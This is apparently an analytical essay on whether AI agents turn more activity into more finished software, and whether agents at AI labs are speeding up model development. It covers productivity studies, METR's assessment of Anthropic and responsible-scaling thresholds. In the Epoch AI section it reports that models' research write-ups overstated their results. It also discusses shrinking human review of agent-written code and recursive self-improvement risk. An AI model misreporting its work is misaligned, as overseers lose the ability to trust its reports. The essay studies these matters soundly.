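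OpenAI and Meta both require approval before an agent spends money. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says that agents can pay without seeing the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Meta's Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but each purchase needs its own approval, even from a connected shop with a saved payment method, according to *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026).

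These agents can start tasks without an instruction, a kind of freedom that the coding studies barely measure. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The Dot detects the drop, checks whether the shop matches lower prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. A Dot can also watch apartment listings. The time between human inputs is a poor measure of this freedom, because such an agent could go weeks without input while doing only a few minutes of work.

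Running costs and other companies also restrict what these agents do. Until December 2, Dots were available only on a $100-a-month plan, partly because they use so much computing power. OpenAI then opened them to subscribers paying $20, and Forlini reports that the company now routes some tasks to cheaper models. Some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites, so a user's permission may not be enough for an agent to act there.

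*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action in long, complex tasks, so it recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more to Dots over time. For now, people may review a few purchases a month more attentively than a hundred commands a day. But even early in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one dangerous command in six.

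## Does more agent activity mean more finished work?

An agent that no longer waits for approval can write more code, but that code must go through several more steps before anyone benefits from it. Suppose an engineer at an invoicing software company asks an agent to add a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. The agent writes 400 lines across six files, saves them in three commits, or recorded batches of changes, and opens a pull request, which is a request to add the changes to the company's code. A colleague reviews the change, asks for a correction and then merges it. Two weeks later the company publishes a release, a numbered version of the product, and some customers may eventually use the button.

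Researchers have measured output at almost every step from agent activity to finished work. The increases are usually very large at the start and much smaller at the end.

### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone accepted this code, so it is better evidence of finished work than raw activity is. But if an agent writes 400 lines to add the export button and a careful engineer would have written 100, the line count quadruples for the same feature. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

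The company also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower here too. Neither figure has a comparison group, and Anthropic's models and ways of working changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

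Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the value of the fixes is the harm they prevent rather than four years of saved labour.

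### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests per person. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

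To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted the tools and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Everyone's output also rose in early 2026, and the comparison can't show whether AI caused that shared increase, for example through better automated reviewers. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

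Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted the tools gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Most of the gain came in projects started since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12%, but the true effect could easily be zero.

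Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If the extra spending produced all the extra pull requests, each one cost about $45 in tokens. That is the price of 22 minutes of an engineer's time at Ord's rate of $120 an hour, so the agent's part of the work was cheap, but someone still had to review it.

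### Who reads the extra code?

The company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, but the number with one rose from about 39 to 65 on the same scale. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

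Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, though. People undo a change when they notice it has broken something, and they may not notice a rare security flaw or a confusing design for years, especially if nobody read the code.

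Anthropic has also found human review to be a bottleneck, and now has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude's review adds something to human review. The test doesn't show how many bugs a person would catch and Claude would miss, which matters to a company that replaces human review with Claude's.

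*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same trend in public projects for AI research and development, using 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

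### From commits to releases

The data from He and colleagues cover only the company's own code, before any customer sees it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) track work through to release, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many may have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

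The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, and the last column adds agents that work alone on a task and return a pull request.

| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
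| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

The 180% is a sum of effects on different groups of people. The autocomplete users started using it in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so Demirer and colleagues never observed the whole increase in one group. It is also an average of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 50 to 100. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to about 90%.

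The 30% figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. It also covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. With supervised agents, releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex and GitHub's own agent.

Comparing 2025 with 2024 has a drawback, since anything else that changed between those years can look like an effect of AI. People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if none of that was due to Docker, the 109% for supervised agents would still be mostly real, but a 20% rise in releases is small enough for this kind of error to matter. (The Docker effect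 on releases was much smaller than the agents' effect, according to the paper.)

These studies don't isolate output scaling, because the models improved while people were learning to use them. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the better models. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. But only 36 developers at the company studied were still working without AI after the third release, and better automated reviewers may have helped them too. The timing in the GitHub data is therefore stronger evidence, and some of the extra output probably came from better models.

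### More apps, but not more downloads

Demirer and colleagues also counted the new apps released in app stores each month, with or without the use of AI, though a released app may still go unused. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's store had been shrinking for years, but its new apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000.

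Total use of the new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the researchers counted ratings instead. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the extra apps aren't giving users better matches for their needs, because a larger share of new apps fail to find even a small audience. The evidence doesn't establish this, since the number of apps that find an audience can rise while the share falls. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people could be switching to apps that suit them better, which would benefit them without adding to total use.

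These figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell directly to other businesses, so the export button in the invoicing program would never appear in them.

### Why people overestimate their own gains

An estimate like the fourfold gain at Anthropic avoids the problems of counting lines or releases, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from well-known projects they regularly worked on, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The developers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still felt it had made them faster.

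The 19% slowdown is out of date, since both the models and the harnesses have improved a great deal. It was also measured on people working on code they knew very well. The gap between how fast developers felt they were working and their measured speed is the more durable result. A year before that study, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had 96 Google engineers complete the same task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

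METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no gain.

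METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put people off. And agents make it hard to record how long a task takes, because a developer can work on something else while an agent runs. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large one.

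Even an accurate estimate of speed can be a poor guide to value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. One reason is that AI changes which tasks people choose. If someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, which is a 3.9-fold speed-up even if the website has little value.

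The estimates of value may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Why do the gains shrink?

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to steps that people still do. They use the CES formula described earlier, and assume that people put the same effort into each later step as before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, it becomes

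$$G = \left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

where A is the factor by which output grows at one step and G is the factor at the next. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then gives 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, three steps later, 1.09 for releases. The measured figure for releases was 1.10. Unlimited code would still raise releases by less than 10%, because somebody has to test the product, decide what goes into it and publish it.

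Releases rose by 20% with supervised agents, above that ceiling, so agents seem to help with some of the later steps too. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer saying that some of the remaining bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that AI still does badly. The formula's good fit doesn't prove that human effort is the cause, because the formula has two adjustable values and only five results to match. Gains would also shrink in the same way if much of the new code wasn't worth releasing.

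The extra code may have low value. People write the features they need most first, so when code takes less effort to write, they move on to features they need less. The apps without users fit this explanation, as do METR's respondents, who reported larger gains in speed than in value. But users may also be hard to reach, because people don't have more time to try new apps when there are more of them.

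The benefits may also take time to appear. At He and colleagues' company, output took ten months to approach the target, and in the GitHub data, releases rose gradually after people adopted a tool. Most of the app-store data cover barely a year of widespread agent use, and a new product can easily take longer than that to find customers.

Finally, the measures may create part of the gap. Agents often write longer code than people do, which inflates the first row of the table. Counting releases can understate growth in output, because a company that publishes a new version every two weeks will publish 26 a year whether each one contains ten improvements or thirty.

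All four explanations could be true at once, but different evidence would support each of them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Slow human steps | Teams that randomly receive extra reviewers and testers publish much more than teams that don't |
| Low-value work | Customers use AI-written features less than earlier features, even when both are equally easy to find |
| Delay | Releases and use catch up as researchers follow the same developers for several more years |
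| Poor measures | Independent judges find more improvements in each release, without knowing which ones AI helped to write |

So far, the most direct evidence is for slow human steps, because He and colleagues saw the load on each reviewer double. But their company moved much of the review to machines and kept merging, so review didn't stop output from growing, at least by the company's own measure. We don't know whether its customers got twice as much useful software. Following a random sample of its pull requests through to use would help answer that, and a company could do this with records it already keeps.

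### What can economy-wide figures show?

Anthropic reports that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Demirer and colleagues found that merged pull requests and new projects on GitHub also rose above their long-term trends from early 2025. Merged pull requests rose more than new projects, as one would expect if gains shrink at later stages. However, a 14-fold rise in commits is not evidence of a 14-fold rise in useful software.

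National productivity statistics come much closer to measuring value. They usually track an economy's output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. But they are too coarse to show the effect of agents reliably. Suppose programmers account for 2% of an economy's labour costs, and agents raise their useful output by 50% over three years. That adds roughly 1% to the economy's productivity, or about a third of a percentage point a year. If their useful output rises by only 10%, it adds less than 0.07 points a year. Recessions, changes in energy prices and revisions to the data can easily move the figures by more than that.

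The statistics also miss some benefits. A free app that saves people time at home adds almost nothing to measured output. Books may be a similar case. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers still benefited from the many extra titles that each found a small audience, and sales figures would show only part of that benefit.

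Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He et al. note that the computers companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work and taught people new skills. In Fortune, the economist Daron Acemoglu makes a similar argument about AI, warning that businesses that rush to automate everything won't get the gains they expect.

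The precedent makes a delay plausible, but it doesn't show that a large gain is coming, because a technology with little economic value would also have no visible effect on the early figures. If national productivity does rise, the total alone won't show whether the cause was more agents, better models or something unrelated to AI. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies that adopted agents at different times, and measure what those companies sold as well as how much code they wrote.

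## When does more output lead to better models?

Agents at an AI company can help build its next model. Suppose an agent running on model A rewrites part of the company's training software, so that training needs 10% less computing power. The company uses the saved computing power for a longer training run, which produces model B, slightly better than A. It then puts B in the same harness and gives it the same software to improve.

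Model A's weights stayed fixed while it did output scaling, and people trained Model B. B is better partly because of A's work, and B may do more for its own successor than A did for B. This loop runs through the company, which trains each new model, without any system rewriting itself.

In the terms of Liu and colleagues' survey, the improver is the whole company, including its staff, agents and computers. Each new model upgrades one part of it. How much faster the company then improves its models depends on how much that part contributes and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

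### From an idea to the next model

An improvement has to get through several steps before it can help with the next one.

| Step | What it involves | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Deciding which problems matter and when to give up on one | A bad choice may take months to reveal itself |
| Ideas | Proposing a specific change | Researchers use up the easy ideas first |
| Code | Writing the change and the software to test it | Someone has to review the code |
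| Experiments | Running small trials and interpreting them | Trials wait for chips, and small models can mislead |
| Computing | Getting chips and using them efficiently | New data centres take a long time to build |
| Training | Running the full-scale training and fixing crashes | A long run takes time no matter who designed it |
| Release | Testing the model and putting it to work | Safety problems can delay it |

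Suppose the whole cycle takes 12 months, and writing code takes three of them. Agents that write the code ten times faster shorten the cycle to 9.3 months. They may also help indirectly, by letting researchers test ideas they would otherwise have skipped.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still has only the previous generation. The last step of the loop can therefore begin as soon as the company's own researchers get the model.

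### Making training cheaper

Google DeepMind completed a small version of this loop in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests determine which are kept. AlphaEvolve found a way to split up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini that made them 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve made one operation in training 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1% because the rest of the training ran at its old speed. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the old speed, the operation accounted for about 5% of the original training time. Saving 1% in each of ten generations would reduce the computing power needed by less than 10%. AlphaEvolve ran on models that are now old, so its result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model can help train its successor without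 causing rapid growth.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text. In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

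Karpathy found that changes discovered on a smaller model also worked on a larger one. The loop depends on this, because a company can't afford hundreds of full-scale training runs. But Karpathy's larger model was still tiny compared with frontier models.

Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model, asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, since it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

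Agents also help keep training runs going. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

All of these tasks have a clear goal and a quick test, as factoring does.

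### Choosing what to try

Anthropic's agents went further in the experiment on weak supervisors described earlier, where they recovered 97% of a performance gap and two researchers recovered 23%. The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, the agents would have reached 79.4% and the researchers 64.6%.

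The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and a method that works only on the small models used to develop it doesn't improve the next frontier model.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step in a research session. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

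Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude's suggestions would beat the researcher's choices more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly in over two thirds of cases. Claude may still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell which suggestions to take.

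Epoch AI set two models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method cut training costs by 20%, a method with 15% of that gain would cut them by 3%.

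The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This is a serious problem in a loop, because a company that believed the write-ups could commit a large training run to a method that barely works. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though their training data already included the human method. Epoch AI can therefore run a clean version of this test only with methods too recent to be in the models' training data.

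In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting studies. Two studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can carry out a whole project and still produce research that experts in the topic won't accept.

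These results suggest that agents are much better at pursuing a goal with a score than at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic argues that deciding may matter less than people think, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend their time choosing directions and agents do the rest, each researcher can direct far more work.

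More output could speed up progress considerably, even if agents never learn to choose well what to work on. But someone still has to direct the extra work and interpret the results, and Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than the company can pursue. The best test is whether the company's models have started to improve faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to find out when more output leads to better models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

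Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR analysed it in several ways.

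| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Fithian's analysis of time horizons had the same problem, because the same increase in score can be easy in one part of the range and hard in another.

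METR offers two explanations for why the figure pooled across developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the pooled figure may be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

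The result was higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The gap could mean that outsiders had too little information or that METR's estimate is too high.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about the 80%. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more.

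METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One may be the spread of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, and that the best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

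That could account for a good part of METR's result. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month baseline. Suppose its models improved at a rate of 1 before then and 2.5 ever since, with no further acceleration. The average over the baseline would be about 1.6, so progress after October 2025 would look about 1.5 times as fast even if AI had done none of the research. (The calculation leaves out the one-off jump that Epoch AI also found when reasoning models arrived, which would raise the baseline and reduce the apparent speed-up.)

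METR may have good reasons to reject this explanation, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks among the missing material.

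METR alone controlled its conclusions and took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These precautions make the conclusions more credible, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is very important to whether the loop can speed up, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

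*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", meaning early indications that this could happen soon. For now, most of the effect comes from AI helping people do research.

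### Twice the progress may need ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of two things:

$$E = M \times C$$

where C is the computing power used in training, and M measures how efficiently the company's methods turn it into capability. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. So if C keeps growing at its old rate, M has to speed up by more than E does. To speed up total progress by a factor s, the growth of M has to speed up by

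$$s + (s-1)\,\frac{g_C}{g_M}$$

where the two g's are the earlier growth rates of C and M. If those rates were equal, doubling total progress requires M to grow three times as fast as before. If C had been growing half as fast as M, the factor is 2.5. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so quadrupling labour with the same computing power doubles the pace of research. The required gain in labour is then the square of the speed-up in M, or 4 to 9 times.

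The table applies this model to other speed-ups that METR considered possible, assuming that C and M had previously grown at the same rate and that AI caused the entire speed-up.

| Speed-up of total progress | Speed-up in the growth of M | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times |

A modest disagreement about benchmarks therefore leads to a very large one about how much work AI is doing. The result also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. In the formula from the debate about computing power, if ρ is −0.5, tripling the pace of research would take about 42 times the labour instead of 9 times. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour would be enough.

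Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that uses up ideas twice as fast needs ever more labour to keep up that pace, and its human workforce isn't growing any faster than before. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, the gain in labour may have to be around tenfold, but considers this figure very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR has good reason for caution, since developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

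Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even the earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely to be literally true. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if each line is as good and as concise as before. In a simple model where code has a weight of one half in research output, eight times the code raises output 2.8-fold. But if half of the code merged now is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output doubles. With the same fourfold growth and a weight of one third, output rises 1.6-fold. Other METR staff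 disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Cotra is more concerned that the process could compound. If today's models speed up research this much, the next ones may speed it up more, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But a single estimate of the current pace can't show whether the pace is still rising. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate, so progress could stay at that rate for some time while AI did more and more of the research.

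### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

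Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors. AlphaEvolve already met that definition in 2025.

The two statements may both be true. AI may have been helping all along without raising the overall rate of progress, if each further gain became harder to find. Google DeepMind released newer models between the two statements, and progress on those may have been faster. But the October report deserves more weight until the company publishes new figures, because it rests on an index measured over time, whereas the later statement is an executive's explanation of the company's success.

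OpenAI's published data mainly cover tasks rather than the pace of progress. Naam used those data to estimate that the agents have a 16-minute horizon. Even agents with that horizon can save a researcher a lot of time, especially if several run at once. But the researcher has to break the work into short pieces and check the results, so most of the direction still comes from people.

Differences in how the companies measure progress could explain part of the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and a company that chose the low end could reasonably report no significant speed-up. A fair comparison would apply the same index, baseline and method to unreleased models from every company.

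### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own rules for managing serious risks, includes a threshold for cases where a company's agents and staff together are making progress much faster, because a policy that applied only to fully autonomous AI would miss them.

Cotra describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

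Neither condition requires an AI system to work alone. A company could cross the threshold while people chose every research direction and approved every training run. An AI that designed its successor without help would satisfy Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but it would not cross the threshold if it worked no faster than people would have.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. A model can make the whole company much faster while still being far from replacing a junior researcher in some parts of the job.

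METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this risk in its February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, according to Brinsa, who reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from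 the private data that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

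Data of this kind can't distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for Anthropic has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could have been above or below 2. The choice of baseline matters more. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress within those 19 months was uneven, using the fastest stretch as the baseline would give a lower ratio. But AI was already helping a little by 2025, so a baseline with no AI help might be slower and the ratio higher.

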